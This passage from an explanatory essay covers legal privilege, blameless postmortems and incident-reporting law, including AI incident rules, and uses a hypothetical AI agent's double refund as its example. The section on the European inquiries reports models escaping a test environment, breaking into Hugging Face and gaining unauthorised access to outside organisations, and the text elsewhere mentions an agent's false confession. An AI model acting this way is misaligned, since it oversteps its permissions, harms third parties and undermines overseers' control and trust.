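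Lawyers were more willing to commission a written report if the client had strong security or if the breach had harmed nobody, and less willing if the security was very poor. Anyone who studied only the written reports would therefore see too few of the companies with the most to fix.

The pressure against writing things down was weaker before a breach than after one, when there was most to explain. Lawyers sometimes toned down security assessments or removed alarming red labels, but most of the people interviewed thought companies still tested their defences because the benefit outweighed the legal risk.

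### How far the interview evidence goes

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Half of 23 lawyers is about a dozen people. The percentages that individual lawyers and investigators gave were estimates from memory, as was the comparison with the years before Capital One. Some interviewees also had a financial interest, because investigators sell reports and lawyers who specialise in breaches win business by stressing privilege. Even so, the lawyers were describing instructions they had given, and investigators who received such instructions gave similar accounts.

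It is harder to say how much of this the Capital One ruling caused. Lawyers already preferred spoken reports in many internal investigations, and the researchers say only that the ruling accelerated the trend. A stronger study would count the written reports in insurers' files before and after June 2020 and check whether companies without reports suffered more repeat attacks. The researchers did neither and left that kind of measurement to later work.

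In US hospitals, however, law professor Joanna Schwartz found little sign that malpractice suits seriously damaged safety work, and some hospitals learned about their own weaknesses from the suits. Her evidence, published in 2013, came from a national survey of healthcare professionals and 35 in-depth interviews with people who managed risk and patient safety. Because the survey relied on what people reported, it did not measure how many candid analyses went unwritten. Many US states also shield hospitals' internal reviews by statute, so hospital staff may have less to fear than a breach investigator.

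### What lawyers advise in 2026

Reed Smith's 2026 guide on industrial accidents tells companies to run two investigations rather than stay silent. Engineers and managers run the first to repair the damage and prevent a recurrence, and they assume an opponent could obtain anything they write. Lawyers direct the second, which has its own files, its own list of recipients and an engagement letter that truthfully describes the expected dispute. The guide also tells companies to keep source evidence, technical analysis and legal opinion separate, and to preserve unfavourable findings and theories that turned out to be wrong.

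The chemical company DuPont used this structure after two workers died in an accident. Its general counsel started an investigation and brought in safety staff and an outside specialist. In 2021 a federal court in New York accepted that the resulting root-cause report was work product, but ordered DuPont to produce the factual parts because the only direct witnesses had died and other people's memories had faded. DuPont could black out the analysis and recommendations, the parts of a report that many breach lawyers had tried to keep out of writing altogether.

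After an ammonia leak caused an explosion at Wells Dairy, an executive hired two university specialists. He later swore that he had hired them to help with legal claims, but their 107-page report was about how to run the refrigeration system better. In 2004 Iowa's Supreme Court upheld an order for the company to hand over the report because its text described a business purpose.

A company that investigates every serious failure in the same way, as good safety practice suggests, may lose work-product protection for those investigations, because a court may conclude that they are routine and would have happened without any lawsuit. Reed Smith cites a 1991 case in which a judge held that an insurer's special investigations of arson claims were ordinary business because its policy was to conduct one for every such claim. A company that investigated only when it expected to be sued would have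 a better claim to protection but would learn less.

The two-track advice would give the refund company's engineers a way to record why the ledger was old, but it does not make them willing to write something the supervisor's lawyer may read.

### A simple model of the decision

An illustrative model makes the trade-off clearer. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a company writes a candid analysis of a failure only if

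V > p × q × L

V is what the company expects to gain by learning from the analysis. p is the chance of a lawsuit, and q is the chance that the other side in a lawsuit would obtain the analysis. L is the extra loss the company would then suffer because of the analysis's contents.

If V = $200,000, p = 0.1, q = 0.8 and L = $5 million, the expected legal cost of writing is 0.1 × 0.8 × $5 million, or $400,000. That is twice the benefit, so the company does not write. If a legal protection cuts q to 0.1, the expected cost falls to $50,000 and the company writes. The cost equals the benefit at q = 0.4, so the company writes only when q is below that.

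L is small, and can be negative, for a company that behaved well, because its analysis would help its defence. That fits the interviews, in which lawyers were happier to commission reports about clients with good security. Analyses of the worst failures are therefore the most likely to be missing.

V leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If ten other companies used the same lookup tool and each would save $50,000 by reading the analysis, it would be worth $700,000 in total, but the company writing it would gain only $200,000. The company also treats L as a pure cost, although much of that money may go to someone it harmed. A rule that maximised candour by reducing L to zero could leave victims without compensation.

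Penalties for missing records have the opposite effect. If a regulator required an analysis after every serious failure, a company that was sued without having one might face an additional loss of, say, $2.5 million. Not writing the analysis would then have an expected cost of 0.1 × $2.5 million, or $250,000. Writing it would be worth $450,000 to the company against a legal cost of $400,000, so the company would write it. Spoliation law gives companies a similar reason to keep logs, as OpenAI has found, but not to write an analysis that doesn't yet exist.

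### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build AI models. Other news organisations later joined the litigation. One question was how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users, and the conversation logs were the obvious evidence. But OpenAI routinely deleted some logs, including chats that users had chosen to erase.

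On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered the private chats of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the newspaper's request inappropriate and said the company would appeal. In October 2025 Wang ended the general duty, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and those from certain accounts the plaintiffs had identified.

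#### Twenty million conversations

The two sides also argued over how many logs OpenAI should hand over. According to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's running account of the case, the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The plaintiffs later asked for 120 million. OpenAI proposed 20 million, which the plaintiffs accepted as a first step, but OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample.

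In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million ChatGPT user logs with personal details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that, in her view, OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk when a court order already restricted access to the logs. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that a disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

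The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and chats by ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI first delivered it in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, made with an AI tool. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January.

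In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered the company to hand over parts of its president's journal. A journal is likely to be more candid than most business records, and other executives may now hesitate to keep one.

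#### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their brief, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, continued to delete logs after the preservation order, and made tens of billions of other conversations unsearchable by compressing them. They say it also replaced more than 1.7 million conversations in the agreed sample, over a million because it had deleted the originals and the rest because of a processing error. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online.

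They also allege that OpenAI told the court it had no tool to search its logs for their articles, when it already had search tools and a set of 78 million conversations with personal details removed. Much of the testimony behind these claims is blacked out in the public version of the brief, so outsiders cannot check the claims properly. OpenAI had earlier told the court that the 78 million were copies from the same pool of conversations as the sample.

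The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying of their work. They also want the court to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise, to tell the jury about these findings, and to make the company pay the plaintiffs' costs. Their request rests partly on Rule 37(b), which covers violations of court orders, and partly on Rule 37(e), which covers lost data. The difference could matter a great deal because the harshest of these measures require proof under Rule 37(e) that OpenAI meant to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence.

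OpenAI denies the accusations. A spokesperson quoted in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) called them "blatantly false" and said the newspaper was trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its formal reply in August, accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history". The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the material it produced. It also maintains that the *Times* secretly deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

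The logs that OpenAI preserved have since become part of its defence, and may be its best evidence. On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. If the sample is representative, that is about 12,000 in every ten billion. If the plaintiffs are right about the replacements, the true rate may be higher, so the missing logs matter to both sides.

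The sanctions request appeared to be undecided in early December 2026. There is no ruling on it in OpenAI's running account, which has entries up to 30 October. The larger questions may also not be decided until 2027, since the parties had asked for written arguments to continue until 6 November (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation*, 2026).

#### Lawyers' messages about deleted data

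The same litigation has tested how far privilege protects a company's reasons for deleting data. The plaintiffs want to know why OpenAI deleted collections of pirated books that it had obtained for training. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company's in-house lawyers to share their messages about the deletion, Law360 reported. OpenAI appealed to Stein, who said at a hearing in January that the messages might be privileged but that the company's changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). A log could show when OpenAI deleted the collections, but the plaintiffs also need evidence of what people there were thinking, because they could win far more money if OpenAI knew that it was breaking the law.

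### The claims about Meta's research

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted or suppressed employees' research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022.

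A court ruling the next month is stronger evidence, because the judge had examined internal communications. The District of Columbia was suing Meta over harm to young users, and Meta had claimed privilege over some of its lawyers' advice. Judge Yvonne Williams found that the lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove parts of their findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability. She ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which ends privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed, saying that the exchanges were routine legal advice and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had broken the law.

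Plaintiffs in a separate federal case allege that Meta abandoned a 2020 study after early results suggested that people felt less depressed and anxious when they stopped using Facebook for a week. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed. The allegation does not by itself show that lawyers were behind the decision.

### The case for discovery

If the District's account of Meta is right, discovery exposed the practice that critics say it encourages. General Motors is an older example of both effects. In 2010 Brooke Melton died in a crash in her Chevrolet Cobalt, and her parents sued. An engineer working for them compared ignition switches and found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number, so anyone who searched GM's parts records for the change would have missed it. The family's lawyer questioned GM engineers about the switch under oath in 2013. The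 following year GM recalled about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM then hired a former prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out why the company had taken so long. Some employees told his team that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Fear of lawsuits may have helped to hide the fault inside GM until a lawsuit exposed it.

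Discovery also gives injured people access to evidence that only the company holds. The supervisor cannot prove that the ledger was out of date without the company's records, which the company has little reason to volunteer. But the cost can be high for both sides. AsiaOne reports that the *Times* has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, an amount few individuals could afford.

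The threat of a lawsuit can also give a company a reason to investigate and repair a fault before someone gets hurt. Schwarcz and colleagues take this argument seriously, even though most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and few of the suits succeed. Having nothing in writing is also a legal risk. One lawyer they interviewed did ask for written recommendations, because a judge might see their absence as an attempt to hide information.

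They propose protecting what a company writes while responding to a breach, so that its staff can be frank, and requiring it to disclose more of the underlying evidence. In the most ambitious version of the proposal, software would automatically collect server logs and files after a serious breach, and the company would turn them over to plaintiffs in discovery. Without automatic collection, the company would still choose what to collect, and nobody could later recover data it had never gathered.

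A victim may not be able to interpret raw logs, so the researchers suggest that technology providers could also have to supply tools that turn them into readable reports. The supervisor's decisive evidence is the date on one copy of a ledger. She might find it in the raw logs if she knew to look at step 17, but she would have found it on the first page of an engineer's candid memo.

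## How blameless reviews and protected reports obtain candid accounts

A candid memo would help the supervisor only if an engineer were willing to write it. Some employers try to encourage candour by promising not to punish staff for what they disclose about a failure. That promise binds only the employer, so a plaintiff's lawyer can still ask for the document. In aviation and medicine, US lawmakers and regulators have gone further by limiting how courts and enforcement agencies may use certain reports. AI developers have so far received much less protection of this kind.

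### From bad apples to blameless postmortems

A blameless postmortem is a written review of a failure that looks for causes in the system rather than a person to punish. It draws heavily on the work of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), Dekker criticized what he called the Bad Apple Theory, the belief that a system is basically safe and that removing or retraining careless people will keep it that way. He treats human error as a symptom of deeper problems. People usually do what makes sense to them at the time, so an investigator has to reconstruct what they could see and what they were trying to do, and ignore what everyone learned afterwards.

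John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, applied this to software in a May 2012 essay. He later reposted it on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Allspaw wanted engineers who had contributed to a failure to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Software can log what an engineer typed, but only the engineer can supply the expectations and assumptions.

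Allspaw argued mainly that blame deprives managers of information. An engineer who expects a reprimand leaves out details, so managers know less about how people really do the work. Hidden faults then stay in place and the next failure becomes more likely, which leads to more blame. He denied that blamelessness excuses people from responsibility, because Etsy expected the engineer who made the mistake to explain it to colleagues and help prevent it from happening again.

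Google's engineers described their version of the blameless review in two books on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the first book (2016), tells reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and acted correctly on the information they had. It also describes how Google rewarded candour. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer explained how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. Colleagues awarded him two small cash bonuses, and an audience that included Google's founders applauded.

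The book credits this culture with fewer outages but gives no figures. Google also has plenty of money and engineers, so its reliability alone is weak evidence for the method.

### Reviewing the double refund

Before anything goes wrong, a company should decide what will trigger a review. Google lists common triggers such as data loss, an outage that users notice, and a monitoring failure that leaves a person to discover the problem. The refund company might require a review whenever an agent pays the same claim twice. A fixed rule stops managers from reviewing only the failures of people they dislike. But it also makes the review routine, so the company can lose work-product protection, as did the insurer that investigated every suspected arson.

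The reviewers would next build a timeline from the transcript and the accounts of the people involved. The transcript would show what the lookup tool returned, but only the supervisor could explain that she assumed the ledger was live because nobody had told her the tool worked from copies.

A blaming draft might contain this sentence:

> The supervisor carelessly approved a duplicate refund of £4,800.

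A reviewer could replace it with a causal question:

> What did the approval screen show at step 22, and why did a second refund look correct to someone who read it?

The company can answer that question by retrieving the screen and tracing its contents back to the ledger. However, phrasing a sentence as a question doesn't necessarily remove the blame. "Why didn't the supervisor check the ledger's date?" still blames her and assumes that she could see a date.

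The reviewers then look for contributing causes, and they should not stop at the last person who touched the system. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's 2018 workbook, gives a real example. Google was retiring a rack of servers, and its software erased the disks but failed at a later step. When engineers ran the process again, the software found no active machines in the rack and passed an empty list to the next program. Because of a bug, that program treated the empty list as having no restrictions and sent every machine of that type in the world for erasure, and within minutes all their disks were blank.

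Most users noticed nothing because there was spare capacity, but reinstalling the machines took two days. The workbook includes a deliberately bad review of this outage that blames one employee and uses the phrase "careless ignorance". The good version focuses on the design gaps that let one operation reach so many servers. A similar incident occurred three years later, but the fixes from the original review greatly reduced its speed and extent.

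Such repairs happen only if someone is responsible for them. Google wants every action to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can verify. Its bad example includes an action to make humans less error-prone. For the refund, the actions might look like this:

| Vague action | Action that someone can check | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the lookup tool | The tool returns the ledger's date with every query and rejects any copy more than an hour old | Lead data engineer |
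| Make approvals safer | The approval screen shows the ledger's date and the customer's refunds from the last 90 days | Manager of the approval system |
| Remind supervisors to take care | The payment system blocks a second refund on the same order until someone enters a reason | Head of payments |
| Test the agent better | The agent stops and asks for help in 20 test cases with old or missing ledgers | Lead evaluator |

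Senior engineers would then use Google's criteria to check whether the team kept the important data, assessed the full impact, investigated the causes deeply enough, chose suitable actions and told the right people. The workbook's example of a good review came out less than a week after the incident closed, while the bad one took four months, by which time people forget details.

Finally, the company circulates the review. Google makes postmortems available across the company by default, removes anything that could identify a user, and suggests sharing them with customers. A litigator would probably advise restricting circulation. Capital One lost its protection for Mandiant's report partly because it shared the report widely, and the refund company would face the same risk if it sent the review to everyone who could learn from it.

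### When the actor is a model

Dekker's approach relies on asking people why an action seemed right to them. An investigator can ask a model the same question, but the model generates a new answer from the text in its context, and that answer may be false. Under pressure, for example, Salesforce's checkout agent generated a false confession to a fabrication. An investigator also cannot make a model's account more candid by promising job protection.

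The people around the model do have careers to protect. In the refund company, one engineer connected the agent to the lookup tool, and an evaluator may have tested it only with up-to-date ledgers. A manager let it pay up to £5,000 with one approval, which the supervisor gave. If the review concludes that "the model misbehaved", none of the four has to explain anything, and the company never learns whether its tests left out old ledgers.

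Inquiries once ended with "human error" in much the same way, but the employee who was blamed usually had a reason to object. A supervisor who loses her job may hire a lawyer and demand the logs. A model will not do that, so a company can blame it with little risk of a challenge. Engineers would not accept "the script misbehaved" as the cause of Google's disk erasure, and they should not accept the same explanation when an agent fails.

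The comparison with people has a limit, because the refund company could change the model by retraining it, altering its instructions or replacing it. A finding about the model's behaviour is therefore legitimate if it is specific. For example, an engineer can investigate a finding that the model treated an undated ledger as current in nine of ten repeat runs. "Retrain the agent" is too vague to act on, as "retrain the supervisor" would be.

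A blameless review of an AI failure has to protect the people who built the system, evaluated it and approved its release, as well as whoever was monitoring it when it failed. The evaluator in particular must be able to write "I did not test this" without expecting it to appear in her next performance review.

### The aviation shields

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began after a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early, and hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to send detailed warnings to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports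 Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can punish pilots, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the programme to NASA because people would report more freely to an agency that could not penalise them. NASA has run it since April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report unsafe events and hazards. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what they get in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions are met:

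- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA also removes details that could identify the reporter. It returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of reporting, and destroys the original report after processing. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. It keeps the pilot's explanation without the name, which is almost the reverse of an audit trail.

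The waiver does not stop an airline from disciplining the pilot or an injured passenger from suing. It also excludes accidents, so it mostly covers close calls, in which there may be no victim who needs proof.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents separately from the FAA. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of the Board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. The Board's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014) limits this bar to the report in which the Board determines the probable cause. The investigators' factual reports remain admissible, and investigators may give sworn evidence before trial about facts they observed that are not reasonably available elsewhere. They may not give expert opinions, so each side has to hire its own experts.

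The rule was mainly meant to keep the Board from becoming entangled in lawsuits and to limit its influence over them. Any gain in witnesses' candour is a side effect. Even so, the rule shows that a legal system can separate a factual record from an official analysis and maintain both for decades.

A judge can release a cockpit recording to the parties in a case only after reviewing it privately and deciding that a party cannot get a fair trial with just the available transcripts. A protective order then limits the recording's use to that case and bars the parties from showing it to anyone who does not need it for the case.

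### The shield for hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects written analyses of medical errors more directly. A hospital can send reports and root-cause analyses to a federally listed patient safety organisation. Material prepared for that purpose and sent there is generally privileged. Patients cannot obtain it in discovery or use it as evidence, and most subpoenas and disciplinary bodies cannot reach it. In a criminal case, a judge can release it after a private review, but only if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith.

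The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records, and sending a copy to the safety organisation does not protect the original. If a nurse writes in a patient's chart that she gave ten times the intended dose, the patient can obtain it, but the hospital can withhold its later analysis of why two drugs came in nearly identical bottles.

Courts have disagreed with hospitals about whether the federal Act protects reports that state law also requires. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold such records by placing them in its patient safety system. Some of what a hospital files there may therefore not be protected.

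### Whether protection works

The aviation system received about 400 reports a month when it started. According to NASA's briefing, annual volume rose from 90,100 in 2014 to 106,087 in 2023, but fell to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. NASA put the total at more than 2.3 million by April 2026 and said that monthly reports now generally exceed 10,000, although February's figure was 8,846. The staff had issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

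These numbers show that people will use a protected system, but not how much of the growth came from protection. The number of flights also grew, and online forms made reporting easier. Pilots may also file reports mainly to avoid a fine.

Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes. A new law then made reporting compulsory, kept reports confidential and protected reporters from penalties except in cases such as gross negligence. The country's air traffic service, Naviair, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The duty to report and the protection began together, so nobody can separate their effects. But without the protection, controllers would have had to incriminate themselves, and it seems unlikely that so many would have done so willingly.

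Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital nursing units found more detected medication errors in units whose staff rated their managers and working relationships highly. She concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to discuss mistakes, not more likely to make them. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a rise in reported incidents may not mean a decline in safety. A manager who rewards teams for low incident counts may be rewarding them for not reporting incidents.

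Legal protection does not remove every obstacle to reporting. A 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. Staff had not recognised most of the missing events as reportable. Fear cannot explain those omissions, so a stronger privilege would not have corrected them, but a clear list of reportable events might have.

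According to a 2019 report from the same office, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said the organisation's feedback had helped to prevent future harm. The 80% figure reflects hospitals' opinions, and those that found no value in the arrangement may have left or never joined. Commercial flying has become far safer since the aviation reporting system began, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". There is fairly good evidence that protection increases reporting, but the evidence that it reduces harm is mostly indirect.

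### What AI incident laws protect

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

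| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the developer must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Normally 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short plain description |
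| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The chain of events, the harm, the response, and a root-cause analysis |

The state laws serve mainly to notify officials that something has happened, and they define incidents narrowly. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A £4,800 refund would fall far below the threshold, as would most of the close calls that pilots report to NASA.

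The EU code requires much more explanation: a developer's root-cause analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failure of the developer's safeguards. Developers must also report related patterns, such as data on near misses, and keep incident records for at least five years. Because the relevant information may already be lost by the time a developer learns of an incident, the code asks developers to keep track of it beforehand.

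All these rules offer some confidentiality. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. New York largely follows California's approach. In Europe, the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

None of these protections is equivalent to the hospital privilege. Even when a report is exempt from public-records requests, a plaintiff can still ask the developer for its own copy and for the drafts and messages behind it. The protections also include no equivalent of the FAA's waiver. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

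The EU arrangement discourages candour because a developer must send its root-cause analysis to the AI Office, which also enforces the rules. The FAA gave up receiving pilots' reports because it also enforced the rules. A developer will probably still comply, but its lawyers have a strong incentive to edit the analysis first.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if those employees tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections would help an evaluator who wanted to expose a serious risk more than one who wanted to admit that her own test had missed it.

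### The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 are already testing the EU's rules. OpenAI said its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic said a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

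On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether it extends to models that escape from testing, because the Act exempts research. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

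If the Commission fines the companies based largely on what they volunteered, a lawyer at another developer could reasonably advise saying as little as the law allows. The effect on disclosure would probably be smallest for incidents like these, because a hacked organisation may find out and go public itself. It would be greatest for near misses inside a laboratory, which outsiders may never discover and which developers could learn from before anyone is harmed.

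The Commission also has good reasons to investigate. The break-ins affected organisations that had not agreed to any test, and companies could easily avoid penalties if a regulator ignored every incident they disclosed. As a compromise based on the FAA's policy, the Commission could promise lower fines for prompt and complete reports of unintended incidents, and keep full penalties for concealment, recklessness and repeated failures. It could also explain in any decision how much credit each company received for coming forward. Without such a policy, a developer has to guess whether a candid report will reduce its fine or be used as evidence to impose one.

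### Protecting the analysis and disclosing the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose that a company hit by a cyberattack disclose more facts in exchange for a new legal privilege protecting its analysis. The privilege would start when the breach occurs, whether or not the company had called a lawyer. It would cover messages among the company's technical staff as well as reports from outside investigators. The company could share the analysis with insurers, auditors, suppliers and regulators without losing protection. An engineer could then circulate a postmortem as widely as Google recommends, which is very risky under present US law.

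The privilege would not cover security assessments from before the breach. Other scholars and lawyers had proposed protecting those too, but Schwarcz and colleagues saw little need for that and worried that companies would hide ordinary logs and vulnerability scans by routing them through consultants.

They suggest a second protection based on Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which generally bars a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. Most courts do not extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair. A version for cyberattacks would cover more of a company's response. If a company adopted only three of nine recommendations, a privilege could shield the full list, and the evidence rule would stop a plaintiff from using the three improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

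In exchange, companies would have to report more incidents to the government, and the most ambitious version of the bargain would also have logs collected automatically for plaintiffs. The payment card industry already does something similar by requiring a certified investigator to establish the facts after a breach of card data and share the findings with the industry's standards body. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain material from the card investigation, and a court let it withhold much of the material from a separate inquiry led by lawyers. None of the lawyers in the interview study ran two investigations like this, mainly because they thought it too expensive. Automatic log collection might make the factual investigation much cheaper.

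In the double refund case, the bargain would protect the engineer's memo and the postmortem. The supervisor would receive the transcript, the dated ledger rows, the approval screen and the lookup tool's records. She cannot be sure of getting all of these today, because the company is not obliged to keep a full trace before it expects a dispute.

#### The objection from victims

Injured people may still lose evidence they need. Suppose the engineer writes in the memo that the team had known since March that the lookup tool served old data. That sentence could decide a case, because it shows that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. Under the proposal, the supervisor could not obtain the memo. She could obtain any email or repair ticket from March, because those came before the failure, and her lawyers could ask the engineer under oath what the team had known. But if the team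 had only talked about the problem, and the engineer's memory had faded by the deposition, the memo might be the only reliable evidence. Even with software that made the raw logs readable, she could not learn from them what people knew or why they accepted the risk.

Some companies, such as Google, already write candid reviews, and a privilege would take those reviews away from people who can now obtain them. Other companies would not write the memo without protection, so the usual argument that the victim loses nothing is true for them. Nobody has measured how many new analyses a privilege would produce for each existing one it would hide. Protection also helps the supervisor less than it helps future customers, who benefit if the company learns from a memo that she never sees.

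Openness towards victims may also cost companies less than they fear. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but the results give no sign that candour caused a surge in lawsuits.

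A rule like the one for cockpit recordings could reduce the loss. A judge could read the engineer's memo privately and release the sentence about March if the supervisor could not get a fair trial without it. Engineers would then be slightly less certain that their words would stay private. But in the earlier illustrative model, the company chose to write as long as the chance of disclosure stayed below 40%, so a rare exception need not remove the incentive to write.

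Lawmakers could also let a company keep its analysis privileged only if it preserves the relevant logs and hands them over in a usable form. Otherwise, the company would have to give the analysis to the supervisor.

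## How a detailed trace is used to find the cause of a failure

Suppose the company hands over usable logs. The transcript of the double refund shows that the agent read an outdated ledger and later paid, but this does not prove that the ledger caused the payment, because the agent might have paid twice whatever the ledger contained. To find out, an engineer has to list the possible causes and test them, ideally by rerunning the agent with one thing changed.

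### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are design and training choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the human feedback, the scaffold and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or false information.

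Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, or misunderstand what a subscription is and bill customers only once. It might also choose an unsafe way to collect card details, or implement a safe one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" without assuming that models think as people do. They treat these errors as the last step in a chain of causes that begins with system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds that an agent misread a ledger should also look for what led to the misreading.

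For the refund, an engineer might start with this list:

| Kind of factor | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded the model for closing cases quickly | The developer's training records, and runs with a differently trained version |
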